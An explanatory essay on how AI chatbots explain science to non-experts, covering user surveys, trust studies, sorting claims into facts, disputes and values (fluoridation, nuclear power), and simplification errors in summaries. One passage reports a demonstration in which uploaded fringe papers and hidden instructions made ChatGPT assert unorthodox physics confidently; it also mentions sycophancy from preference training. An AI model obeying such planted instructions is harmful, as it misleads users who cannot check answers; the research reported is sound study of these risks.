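# Neutrality and accuracy of AI systems that explain technical material to non-expert users

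## What a lay user asks of an AI explainer, and what can go wrong

Many people now ask chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to explain science, medicine and public policy. Most of them are lay users, with no specialist training in the subject they ask about. An explanation can be inaccurate, meaning that its factual claims, including their scope and certainty, do not match the best available evidence. It can also lack neutrality by favouring one side of a dispute over values, although several rival definitions try to make neutrality more precise.

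A person who has just heard of plans for a nuclear power station twenty miles from home might ask a chatbot, "Is nuclear power safe?" The chatbot has to decide what to compare nuclear power with. Coal kills far more people per unit of electricity, mostly through air pollution, so an answer that starts with coal gives a very different picture from one that leaves it out. The chatbot also has to decide how much space to give Chernobyl and how certain to sound. Scientists can speak firmly about the harm from coal smoke but much less firmly about the lifetime effects of very small doses of radiation, so a reply that sounds equally certain about both will misrepresent one of them. The user may really want to know whether to sign the petition against the plant, and the chatbot can recommend something, decline to, or explain what the choice depends on. Whatever it does, the reply will probably mix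 empirical claims, which evidence could confirm or refute, with expert disagreements that present evidence does not settle and value judgements that evidence alone cannot settle, often without distinguishing them.

### How many people ask

About half of US adults use chatbots, and about four in ten use them to search for information, according to *Americans and AI 2026* from the US polling organisation Pew Research Center (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). Those searches presumably include science questions.

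*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 34% of US adults use chatbots for some health purpose, based on a June 2026 survey. A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% use them to help decide whether to see a doctor. Only 5% of those who use chatbots for health call the answers unhelpful. KFF's poll, *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), gives a similar figure of 32% over the past year. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that, by the company's own count, more than 40 million people worldwide ask ChatGPT a healthcare question each day.

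Fewer people use chatbots for news and politics. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 15% of US adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9% a year earlier. In October, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reported that just 8% were using them for information on the 2026 elections. Globally, weekly use for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). Of those users, 30% want the news made easier to understand, and 33% ask the chatbot to assess how reliable a news source is, so they also rely on it for part of the checking.

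These numbers understate exposure, because search engines now put AI-written summaries above their results, where many people see them without having chosen to consult an AI system. Eddy (2026), in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, found that 77% of US adults come across these summaries at least sometimes.

### Judging what one cannot check

A reactor engineer will usually notice a wrong sentence about reactors, but someone who lives twenty miles from the site will not, and has to judge the answer by whether it reads well, sounds confident and seems complete. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) point out that citizens expect experts to be fluent and take fluency as a sign of expertise, since they have few other signs to go on. This is a fair rule of thumb for people, because someone who talks easily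 about neutron absorption has probably spent years studying it. But a language model writes fluently about everything, so its fluency is not a sign of expertise.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested answers to legal questions and found almost no relation between how on-topic an individual answer was and whether it was correct. The correlation was 0.08, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. In health answers, a confident tone is a similarly poor guide to accuracy. PsyPost reported a study in which almost half of 250 chatbot answers to health questions were problematic, yet the chatbots wrote with consistent confidence and refused to answer only twice.

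In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people a question with a model's explanation of its answer and asked how likely the answer was to be right. Most participants had no expertise in the subject, so they had to judge from the wording. They overestimated the model's accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. The models tested, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, have long since been overtaken, but the weakness was in the readers' judgment, and there is less reason to think that has changed. The researchers also matched the wording to the probability the model assigned to its answer, using "I am not sure" for a low probability, for example. People then got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, which suggests a partial remedy.

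*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn from experience which assistants deserve trust. It used questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers, that were hard enough that students in a trial run averaged 47%, about chance. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant, which had a record of always arguing for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong one with others. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the always-wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%, and the researchers concluded that a good record had not increased trust.

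The researchers had instructed the unreliable assistant to argue for falsehoods, which an ordinary chatbot's developer does not do, so the 48% figure does not estimate how often chatbots mislead people. The part about feedback does apply to ordinary chatbots, because no one tells users the correct answer after a chat about, for example, low-dose radiation.

Users could check an answer by opening its sources, and some do. Across 27 countries and territories, the Reuters Institute found that 9% of all respondents use chatbots for news and 4% always or often click through from a chatbot to the original story, which suggests that somewhat under half of chatbot news users do so habitually. Haner reports that 57% of Americans who get news from chatbots told Pew they encounter inaccurate information there at least sometimes, but knowing that chatbots make errors does little to help users judge whether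 a particular answer is wrong.

### Where an answer gets its shape

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developer first trains it on a very large body of writing. For the nuclear question, that includes safety agencies' reports, textbooks, campaign leaflets and forum arguments, and the model learns patterns from all of them. Collins and colleagues argue that this mostly works well in technical subjects because mainstream science dominates what is online.

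A model at this stage continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further. In the most common method, people compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. The developer trains a second model to predict their choices, then adjusts the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. If these people, like lay users, cannot check the content, they will tend to reward what looks right. They may also reward agreement, which is one source of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. Developers also write down principles for the model's behaviour, such as how to handle contested political questions, and train the model to give answers that fit them. Anthropic's document is called a constitution, and OpenAI's is called the Model Spec.

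When a user sends a question, the software usually places other text in front of it. This includes the system prompt, a set of instructions from whoever runs the service, which is normally hidden from the user. It might include instructions to keep answers short or not to give advice on how to vote. Many chatbots also search the web and feed the retrieved pages to the model, which relies heavily on them. Some keep a memory of earlier conversations. If one neighbour once mentioned working for a wind-farm company and the other mentioned a job at the reactor site, they may get different answers to the same question.

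These late additions can override a great deal of training. Collins and colleagues took a standard version of ChatGPT, running GPT-5.1, and did not change the model itself. They uploaded ten papers on each of two topics from viXra, an online archive of unorthodox physics, and added instructions to treat the papers as authoritative and not to compare them with mainstream work. Choosing the papers took about ten hours per topic. Physicists then put questions to both versions and marked the answers out of ten. One question was whether a deeper law of physics explains the fine structure constant, the number that sets the strength of electromagnetism. Physicists do not know yet, and the ordinary version answered roughly that, getting 6 from one expert and 10 from the other. The altered version answered yes, fluently and in detail, and got 1 from each. A newcomer to the altered version could not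 have seen the papers or the instructions. Collins and colleagues call this a demonstration. It shows that such tampering takes little effort, but not how often anyone does it.

### Accuracy and neutrality come apart

Four possible answers to the nuclear question show why a system needs to pass two separate tests.

Suppose the AI first answers that nuclear power causes far fewer deaths per unit of electricity than coal, even counting Chernobyl. It adds that scientists still disagree about very low doses of radiation, and that it is up to residents to decide whether a small chance of a serious accident is acceptable. This answer is accurate and, by most definitions, neutral.

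A second answer gives one line to the death rates, then four paragraphs to evacuated towns, long-lived waste and projects that ran over budget. Every sentence is true, but the framing still pushes the reader towards opposing the plant. Framing is the choice of what to include, stress, name and put first, and experiments have found that it can change attitudes without any false statement.

The third is polite to both camps and gives them equal space, but it wrongly states that coal and nuclear power kill about the same number of people per unit of electricity. A lay user may well find it the most trustworthy of the four, since its even-handedness is much easier to see than its error.

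The last one fails the accuracy test by claiming that a power reactor can explode like an atomic bomb, and the neutrality test by concluding that no sensible person would live near one.

An expert can catch the errors in the third and fourth answers by checking each claim against the evidence. The second answer would pass this check because it contains no false claims. Judging whether an answer is slanted requires looking at its whole selection of facts and deciding what a fair selection would contain, which is difficult. Supporters of the plant will say that coal is the obvious comparison. Opponents may reply that the real alternative is wind and solar power, which also cause very few deaths, and that leading with coal is itself a slant.

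Some evaluations score accuracy separately from other qualities of an answer. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, had journalists from 22 organisations grade more than 3,000 answers to news questions from four AI assistants. They judged accuracy apart from sourcing, context and whether the answer distinguished opinion from fact. According to the EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), 45% of answers had at least one significant problem and 20% had major problems of accuracy. So at least a quarter of the answers had a significant fault of some other kind, most often in their sourcing, that a check for factual errors alone would have missed.

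### Four statistical terms

Much of the evidence on AI explanations comes from randomised experiments. Jones and colleagues, for example, assigned people at random to a reliable or an unreliable assistant. Any other differences between the groups, such as how trusting their members were, were due to chance, so a large difference in the results must come from the assistant. A survey that found that trusting people rely more on chatbots could not show whether the trust caused the reliance or the reliance caused the trust.

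An odds ratio compares the odds of an event in two groups, where the odds are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. With feedback, the reliable assistant persuaded people 67% of the time, which is odds of 67 to 33, or about 2.0. The unreliable one persuaded them 21% of the time, which is odds of 21 to 79, or about 0.27. The odds ratio is therefore about 7.6, where 1 would mean no difference. Because 67% is only about three times 21%, this does not mean "7.6 times as likely", though it is easy to misread it that way. The odds ratio is close to the ratio of the probabilities only for rare events.

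Studies of persuasion often report attitude change in standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. If residents rate their support for the plant from 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of 25, and reading a chatbot's answer raises the average by 5 points, the shift is 0.2 standard deviations. That would move a person from the middle of the group to above about 58% of it. The unit lets researchers compare a study that used a 100-point scale with one that used a 7-point scale.

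A 95% confidence interval is a range around an estimate that shows how far off the estimate could be because of chance in the sampling. Researchers calculate it by a method that captures the true value in 95 out of 100 repetitions of a study. If the broadcasters' 3,000 answers were a simple random sample, the interval for their 45% figure would be about 43% to 47%. When the interval for a difference between two groups includes zero (or, for an odds ratio, includes 1), the data are compatible with no difference. The interval accounts only for chance in the sampling, so if the journalists graded too harshly, the true figure could be well below 43%.

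## Sorting an answer into facts, expert disagreement and value judgements

A chatbot's answer about a nuclear plant can easily mix facts, expert disagreements and value judgements. A developer can keep them separate, as the EBU's graders wanted, by having the system sort its claims before it writes the answer.

### The procedure

1. Break the question into single claims. A claim is single if someone could accept it and reject everything around it. "Fluoride is a cheap way to protect children's teeth" contains two, one about cost and one about effect.
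2. Ask of each claim whether evidence could settle it. It helps to imagine two people who disagree and ask what observation would make one of them give way.
3. If evidence could settle the claim, ask whether it has. Recent reviews by independent bodies are the best guide. They may agree, or qualified people may still dispute the point, or hardly anyone may have studied it.
4. Label what remains as a value judgement.
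5. Show the kind of claim in the wording. Assert what the evidence has settled. Attribute a disputed claim to the people who hold it, with their reasons. Set out a value judgement as a choice for the user.

Some empirical claims look like value judgements. "Most residents oppose fluoridation" is about what people value, but a poll could settle it. "If the town wants less tooth decay, fluoride will help" is also empirical, because the "if" leaves the choice of goal to the town.

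Claims containing "should" usually need splitting again. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume is usually read as arguing that factual statements alone can't lead to a conclusion about what ought to be done without a premise that already contains an "ought". So when a chatbot moves from evidence to a recommendation, it has added a value judgement somewhere, and sorting the answer should reveal it.

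An answer's wording can understate or overstate how much experts agree. "Some scientists say coal smoke kills people" makes a settled finding look contested, while "Low-dose radiation is harmless" presents one side of an expert disagreement as fact.

### Should my town add fluoride to its water?

Fluoride is a mineral that occurs naturally in water, and many towns add more to prevent tooth decay. A resident who asks a chatbot whether the town should add fluoride probably wants a yes or no, but the answer rests on a dozen or so smaller claims. Most of the factual claims depend on the dose, in milligrams of fluoride per litre of water (mg/L).

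| Claim | Dose | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| The US recommended level is 0.7 mg/L and the legal limit is 4.0 mg/L | As stated | Settled fact |
| Fluoride in water marks some people's teeth | 0.7 mg/L | Settled fact, though the share of people is uncertain |
| Fluoride in water causes cancer | Levels studied so far | Empirical, not established |
| Children with higher fluoride exposure have lower IQs on average | Above 1.5 mg/L | Empirical, supported with moderate confidence |
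| Fluoridated water lowers children's IQ | 0.7 mg/L | Expert disagreement |
| Starting fluoridation today reduces children's tooth decay | Usual fluoridation levels | Empirical, probably true but not settled |
| Fluoridation narrows the gap between rich and poor children's teeth | Usual fluoridation levels | Empirical, unknown |
| Slightly less decay is worth more marked teeth | 0.7 mg/L | Value judgement |
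| A town may treat everyone's water without each person's consent | Any | Value judgement |
| A town may go ahead until someone proves harm | Any | Value judgement |
| Fluoridated water is safe | 0.7 mg/L | Mixed, needs splitting |
| My town should add fluoride | 0.7 mg/L | Policy claim resting on the others |

The chatbot should start with what the town is allowed to do. Utah and Florida banned fluoridation statewide in 2025, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School, so a town there has no decision to make. Elsewhere, states and towns decide, and the federal recommendation of 0.7 mg/L is only advice, as the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explained in August 2026. ABC News (2026) reported that Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, had said he planned to change the guidance to stop recommending added fluoride.

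The legal limit of 4.0 mg/L applies to natural and added fluoride alike, and the EPA is reviewing it. *Protocol for Developing the Fluoride Human Health Toxicity Assessment* (Dishaw, Austin and colleagues, 2026) gives the plan for that review and explains that the agency set the limit in 1986 to prevent a crippling bone disease. In its latest regular review, the EPA worked out a possible new goal of 0.9 mg/L but left the limit unchanged, partly to wait for research on children's brains. A chatbot that says "your water meets the federal standard" could therefore be describing water at 3 mg/L, twice the level above which reviewers have since linked fluoride to lower IQ. The town's own water matters too, since wells in some areas naturally exceed 0.7 mg/L.

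Studies from 1975 or earlier showed that water fluoridation clearly reduced tooth decay in children, according to *Does adding fluoride to water supplies prevent tooth decay?* (2024), a review by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. Most toothpaste has contained fluoride since then, and the benefit now looks much smaller. In two later studies with 2,908 children, starting fluoridation was associated with about a quarter of a tooth less decay per child. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.03 to 0.52 teeth, which just includes zero. "Proven" is therefore too strong a word for the benefit today, though a model could easily pick it up from older writing.

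The marks on teeth, which dentists call fluorosis, range from faint white lines to brown stains and pits. Cochrane estimates that at 0.7 mg/L of fluoride, about 40% of people have marks of some kind and about 12% have marks that bother them. These figures are totals, and some people in towns with less fluoride presumably have marked teeth too, so the increase from adding fluoride would be smaller.

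### IQ and the dose

The claim about IQ best shows why an answer needs to include the dose. The National Toxicology Program's *Fluoride Exposure* summarises a review that this US federal programme completed in 2024. The review concluded, with moderate confidence, that higher exposures, such as drinking water with more than 1.5 mg/L, are associated with lower IQ in children, but it found too few data to tell whether 0.7 mg/L has any effect. "A government review linked fluoride to lower IQ" is therefore true, but would probably mislead a resident whose town is considering 0.7 mg/L.

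Although 0.7 is less than half of 1.5, that comparison does not fully settle the matter, because the National Toxicology Program looked at total exposure, including tea, food and toothpaste. Dishaw and colleagues estimate that Americans get only 40% to 70% of their fluoride from drinking water. Someone who swallows a lot of toothpaste may therefore be closer to the higher exposures than you would expect from their tap water alone. An association also does not prove that fluoride caused the difference.

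Experts disagree about whether fluoride in water affects children's IQ at levels near 0.7 mg/L. Taylor, Eftim and colleagues (2025), in *Fluoride Exposure and Children's IQ Scores*, combined 74 studies, none of them from the United States, and rated 52 as having a high risk of bias. They found no association for fluoride in water below 1.5 mg/L. For fluoride in urine below 1.5 mg/L, they found an association of about 0.08 standard deviations, or roughly one IQ point, for each extra milligram per litre. Urine reflects fluoride from every source, so a level in urine does not translate directly into a level in water.

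A system that reads only abstracts could be misled here. Taylor and colleagues report in their abstract that the better studies showed lower IQ even for water with less than 1.5 mg/L of fluoride. That finding comes from three studies with 879 children, and its confidence interval runs from −0.91 to 0.26 standard deviations, which is compatible with a large loss, no effect or a modest gain.

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) reviewed much the same literature in its *Updated consumer risk assessment of fluoride in food and drinking water* (2025). Of four reliable studies that followed children over time at 0.7 to 1.4 mg/L, two suggested lower IQ and two did not. Where researchers saw a loss, it was 1 to 4 points. EFSA considered a loss of that size harmful if real, but thought other differences between the families, such as parents' education, might explain it.

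The most relevant American evidence suggests that fluoridated water has no effect on cognition. Warren, Rumore and colleagues (2026), in *Municipal water fluoridation, adolescent IQ, and cognition across the life course*, used records on 10,317 people who finished high school in Wisconsin in 1957. They compared people who had fluoridated water from birth, from age 8, from age 14 or not at all, and adjusted for family income, parents' education and similar differences. Neither IQ at 16 nor scores on tests of thinking up to age 80 differed reliably between the groups. But the researchers inferred exposure from where people lived, without measuring intake. The participants also grew up before fluoride toothpaste was common, so the study is weaker evidence about the effects of children's total fluoride intake today.

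Experts even disagree about whether there is a hazard to investigate. In *Fluoride and Neurodevelopmental Hazard Modelling*, Kumar, Moss and colleagues conclude that research has not shown enough of a hazard to justify the next steps of a risk assessment, and that the public can be reassured about fluoridation. The EPA is taking those next steps. Dishaw and colleagues accept from earlier reviews that fluoride can harm brain development at some dose, and plan to determine that dose. A fair answer would attribute both positions and give the reasons for the disagreement, mainly the mixed results at low doses and the difficulty of ruling out other causes.

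### From the sorted claims to an answer

Some empirical claims are unsettled because few people have studied them, and the answer should not invent two opposing camps of experts. Supporters of fluoridation often say that it helps poor children most. Cochrane found only one study since 1975 that looked at this, and could not tell whether they are right. A chatbot can say that nobody has good evidence on this. The claim that fluoride causes cancer is slightly different, because several agencies have examined it and none found enough evidence to conclude that it does.

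Value judgements can be harder to spot when scientists make them. David Savitz, an epidemiologist quoted in the American Dental Association's ADA News, called it "foolhardy" to interfere with fluoridation without clear evidence that it brings no benefit or compelling evidence of harm. That puts the burden of proof on those who want to stop. Someone else could put it on those who want to add a substance to everyone's water, and no study would show who was right. Savitz was also defending an established practice, so his argument is weaker for a town that has never fluoridated its water.

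An answer built from the sorted claims might read:

> The first things to check are whether your state allows fluoridation and how much fluoride your water already contains. The recommended level is 0.7 milligrams per litre. At that level, about one person in eight has marks on their teeth that bother them. The benefit today is probably small, around a quarter of a tooth less decay per child, and it could be zero. Studies link levels above 1.5 to lower IQ in children. Experts disagree about the effect at 0.7. A large Wisconsin study found none, while some studies elsewhere found a loss of a few points that may have other causes. You might support the plan if a small reduction in decay across the whole town matters most to you, or oppose it if you think a town should have strong evidence of benefit before it treats everyone's water.

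The answer leaves out cancer and the gap between rich and poor, which the user did not ask about. It also gives no verdict.

### Rules from older institutions

Encyclopedias and scientific advisers faced this problem long before chatbots did. Under Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy, editors should represent fairly, and in proportion, the significant views that reliable sources have published. The policy's rules are close to the wording step above. Editors should not state opinions or seriously contested claims as facts, so an editor who includes the view that fluoridation is a triumph of public health has to say who holds it. They should not present facts as opinions either, so they state an uncontested finding plainly, without "according to". They should also use non-judgemental language.

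Listing who holds which view works well for an encyclopedia, whose readers want to learn about a subject. It is less useful to a resident who has to vote on Tuesday, because it can leave them no closer to a decision.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, aims to be policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive. It often does this with conditional statements. Its 2018 report on 1.5 °C of warming described what holding warming to that level would take, including net-zero carbon dioxide emissions around 2050, without telling governments to do it. In 2001 the IPCC also declined to define "dangerous" climate change because it considered this a value judgement for political processes to make, although research could inform it. A chatbot can treat "safe" in much the same way and report the risks at 0.7 mg/L without deciding how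 much risk is acceptable.

In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the American political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. contrasts the issue advocate, who narrows the options towards a favourite, with the honest broker, who lays out a range of options and the consequences of each. He criticised "stealth" advocacy most strongly, in which experts present a political preference as if it followed from the science. An answer about fluoride that gives only the harms, or only the benefits, followed by "the science is clear" would fit that description.

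Pielke also explains when facts alone are enough. If a tornado is heading for a room full of people, they all want to survive, so information about its path practically settles what to do. In a dispute over abortion, no amount of information would produce agreement, because people want different things. Fluoridation is somewhere between the two, since good evidence of brain damage at 0.7 mg/L would probably end the argument in most towns, but good evidence that fluoridation is harmless would not resolve the objection about consent.

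### Values inside the facts

The main objection to sorting is that value judgements have already helped to establish the facts. The American philosopher Richard Rudner gave the classic argument in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner argued that we need much better evidence to accept that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than to accept that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

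A little arithmetic shows the force of this. Let *p* be the probability that water at 0.7 mg/L lowers IQ. If a chatbot warns people and the water is harmless, they lose some protection against decay, at a cost *D*. If it reassures them and the water is harmful, children lose IQ points, at a cost *Q*. Warning has the lower expected cost when *p* × *Q* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *D*, which is the same as

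*p* > *D* / (*D* + *Q*).

Someone who considers the lost IQ nine times as bad as the extra decay should want a warning once *p* passes 10%, while someone who considers them equally bad would wait for 50%. They could agree on every study and still disagree about whether it is established enough to say that fluoridated water harms children.

In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas extended the argument to the uncertain choices scientists make well before they reach a conclusion. Each choice can err towards false alarms or towards missed harm. One of her examples came from research on dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers at different times counted different numbers of tumours. How to classify a borderline slide is a technical decision, but it affects how dangerous the chemical looks.

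Dishaw and colleagues list fluoride limits that four health agencies derived from one 1942 study of children's teeth. Each agency had to decide which marks on the teeth count as harm. Three of the four also chose a percentage of children with such marks, and used a cautious estimate of the fluoride concentration that would produce that percentage.

| Agency | Marks counted as harm | Share of children | Resulting concentration |
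|---|---|---|---|
| EPA, 2010 | Severe | 0.5% | 1.87 mg/L |
| Health Canada, 2010 | Moderate and severe | 1% | 1.56 mg/L |
| EFSA, 2025 | Mild, moderate and severe | 5% | 1.4 mg/L |
| California, 2008 | Moderate and severe | None chosen; highest level with no observed harm | 1 mg/L |

The EPA regarded moderate marks as mainly a matter of looks. EFSA counted them as harm because people may suffer psychologically from how their teeth look. Dental research can't settle which view is right, so the sentence "fluoride is harmless below 1.5 mg/L" would contain a value judgement even if every measurement were perfect. The EPA says openly that, for its new assessment, it plans to consider "U.S. policy and precedent" alongside the research when it decides which marks are harmful.

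An answer also depends on which outcomes its sources assess. The EPA's new assessment will leave out fluoride's benefits, because its purpose is to find a harmful dose. The National Toxicology Program did not assess benefits either. Cochrane looked for evidence on adults' tooth decay and found no eligible studies. A chatbot that draws only on the two federal sources could report them accurately and still not tell a resident about the benefits the town has to weigh against the risks.

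### Replies, and what is left of the sorting

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and let other people weigh the consequences themselves. In the arithmetic above, the scientist would supply *p* and the town would supply *D* and *Q*. Rudner had anticipated this reply and argued that settling on a value of *p* is itself accepting a hypothesis. Jeffrey answered that holding a degree of belief is different from accepting something as true, which seems right to me in principle.

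Experts rarely publish a single probability. The National Toxicology Program's "moderate confidence", for example, is one of four levels, and reviewers had to judge which level fitted.

Isaac Levi defended science with a different argument in *Must the Scientist Make Value Judgments?* (1960). He argued that scientists commit themselves to shared standards of inference, which determine how much evidence is enough. The 95% confidence interval is one such convention. Someone chose the 95% figure, but it applies whether or not a researcher likes fluoridation, which limits how much personal politics can affect a result. Levi's argument helps less where the standards themselves differ, as they did among the four agencies.

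The most useful defence for a chatbot is the philosopher Gregor Betz's *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013), which argues that scientists can avoid controversial value judgements by hedging their statements until the statements are beyond reasonable doubt. Saying "Water at 0.7 mg/L does not affect IQ" requires deciding how much evidence is enough. Saying "Reviewers found too few data to tell whether 0.7 mg/L affects IQ" requires little or no such decision, and both sides in the town could accept it. But the resident learns less from the hedged sentence, and a chatbot that hedged everything would be useless and would misrepresent findings that deserve firm wording.

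Douglas argues in *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009) that values may help to decide how much evidence is enough, but may never replace evidence. For example, wanting fluoridation to be harmless is no reason to believe that it is. Hilary Putnam denied that every statement fits neatly into one category, fact or value, but accepted that the distinction is useful for some purposes.

Sorting works well for clear facts and clear value judgements. The evidence that coal kills more people than nuclear power per unit of electricity is strong enough to pass any reasonable threshold, and whether a town may treat water without everyone's consent is a value judgement whatever the research finds. Claims such as "fluoridated water is safe" are harder to sort. A system can handle most of these by replacing the loaded word with the dose, the outcome and the size of the risk, and by naming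 the standard when it repeats an official limit. For example, "below the level at which the EPA expects severe damage to enamel" is clumsier than "safe", but readers can see what it covers.

### How language models sort claims

Researchers already use language models for a rough version of this sorting. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used GPT-5.1 to classify 2,262 posts as claims of fact, value or policy. The posts came from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Claims of fact were those that evidence or logic could in principle decide, claims of value were judgements of merit, morality or importance, and claims of policy were arguments for or against a course of action. GPT-5.1 classified 44.7% of the posts as value, 28.0% as fact and 27.3% as policy.

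The researchers checked the labels against those of human annotators and a second model, but the task was easier than the one a chatbot faces. GPT-5.1 had to give each post a single label for its main claim. "Should my town add fluoride?" would have been labelled only as policy, although it also involves disputed evidence about IQ and a question of consent. The labels also did not separate settled facts from expert disagreements, which requires knowing the research as well as reading the post.

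Chen and colleagues used the labels in a study of persuasion, in which eight models predicted whether a reply would change the mind of the person who wrote the post. The models' predictions agreed with the actual outcomes only slightly more than would be expected by chance, and were about equally poor for claims of fact, value and policy. A model that can identify the type of claim may still misjudge how people will respond to an argument about it.

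A developer would need a harder test to find out whether a system can do the full sorting. Subject experts could split real answers into single claims and label each as settled, disputed, unknown or a value judgement, and the developer could compare the system's labels with theirs. The test should include mixed claims such as "fluoridated water is safe", with credit for splitting them. The experts should label the claims independently, because where they disagree about whether something is a fact, the system's label cannot be scored simply as right or wrong.

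## Simplifying a finding without changing what it says

A system can classify a claim correctly and still misstate it when putting it into plain words. Research findings come with conditions, such as who took part, what dose they took, for how long, and how sure the researchers are. These conditions lengthen sentences, so a writer who wants a short, clear sentence will usually cut them first.

### Six ways a claim changes

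The first four examples in this table come from summaries that Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) collected for *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, a test of ten language models. The fifth, a small model's paraphrase of a chest X-ray report, comes from *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The last pair is hypothetical and shows how a headline might treat a trial of drugs against blood clots.

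| Change | The finding | After simplification |
|---|---|---|
| Dose and duration dropped | Dulaglutide, at 0.75 or 1.5 mg a week, improved blood sugar control over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes | Dulaglutide is effective and safe for young people with type 2 diabetes |
| Past tense turned into present | Drinking coffee did not cause significantly more extra heartbeats | Coffee does not significantly increase extra heartbeats |
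| Association turned into cause | Among women who had had diabetes in pregnancy, those with more healthy factors had a lower risk of type 2 diabetes | Every extra healthy choice lowers the risk |
| Finding turned into advice | The results support using the Mediterranean diet in patients with heart disease | Patients with heart disease should consider it as a preferred diet |
| Uncertainty lost | Lung disease is one possible explanation for what the X-ray shows | Lung disease explains it |
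| Absolute risk left out | Clots fell from 3.5% of patients to 1.8% | The drug cuts clots by almost half |

In the coffee example, the small change from "did not" to "does not" extends the claim from the people in one trial to everyone who drinks coffee. In the diabetes example, higher incomes or better medical care might explain part of the difference. The advice about diet adds a value judgement, since some people mind giving up other food more than others do.

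The last row depends on the difference between relative and absolute risk reduction. If a share *a* of untreated people and a share *b* of treated people fall ill, the relative reduction in risk is (*a* − *b*) / *a* and the absolute reduction is *a* − *b*. A drug that lowers the risk from 20% to 10% and one that lowers it from 0.02% to 0.01% both "halve the risk", but the first prevents illness in one of every ten people treated and the second in one of every ten thousand.

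### One trial result, written badly and then well

The CRISTAL trial, published in 2022, compared two drugs for preventing blood clots after a hip or knee replacement. Australian hospitals gave patients either 100 mg of aspirin or a 40 mg injection of enoxaparin daily, for 35 days after a hip replacement and 14 days after a knee replacement. The main analysis covered 9,711 people with osteoarthritis. Within 90 days, 3.45% of those on aspirin and 1.82% of those on enoxaparin had a clot that caused symptoms. After allowing for the grouping of patients by hospital, the researchers estimated the difference at 1.97 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 3.41).

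A bad simplification might read:

> Enoxaparin cuts the risk of blood clots after surgery by almost half, so patients should ask for it instead of aspirin.

"Almost half" is correct as a relative reduction, but it doesn't tell a reader that more than 96% of the patients on aspirin had no such clot. "Surgery" now includes heart operations, which the trial did not study. The sentence leaves out the confidence interval. It also ends with advice that the trial alone cannot support, since some patients would accept a slightly higher risk to avoid five weeks of injections. "Cuts" is in the wrong tense, but its causal meaning is fair because the trial assigned the drugs at random.

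A better version keeps the conditions that matter to a patient:

> In an Australian trial, people with osteoarthritis who had a hip or knee replaced took either aspirin or daily enoxaparin injections for two to five weeks. Within 90 days, about 35 in every 1,000 people on aspirin had a blood clot that caused symptoms, compared with about 18 in every 1,000 on enoxaparin. The true difference could plausibly be as small as 5 in 1,000 or as large as 34.

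This version is more than three times as long, which is a drawback. It also leaves out the doses in milligrams, which the patient's doctor would choose anyway. A chatbot could add that about 51 people would have to get the injections instead of aspirin to prevent one clot (1 divided by 0.0197), which some readers find easier to picture.

Peters and Chin-Yee included this trial's abstract in their test. Llama 3.3 wrote in response that enoxaparin "is more effective than aspirin" at preventing these clots after hip and knee replacements. This is much better than the bad version above, but it omits the 90-day period and the patients' osteoarthritis.

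### Ten models and 4,900 summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, Llama 2, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek and three versions of Claude. The models produced 4,300 summaries of 200 abstracts, half from medical journals such as *The Lancet* and half from general science journals such as *Nature*. They also produced 600 summaries of 100 full medical articles.

Two researchers then coded every original and every summary. They marked a text as "generalised" if its conclusions contained at least one of these:

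- a generic, which is an unquantified statement about a whole category, such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events";
- a result in the present tense;
- a recommendation to do something.

A third researcher, who did not know which texts came from models, coded 100 of them and mostly agreed. Agreement ranged from 0.79 to 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

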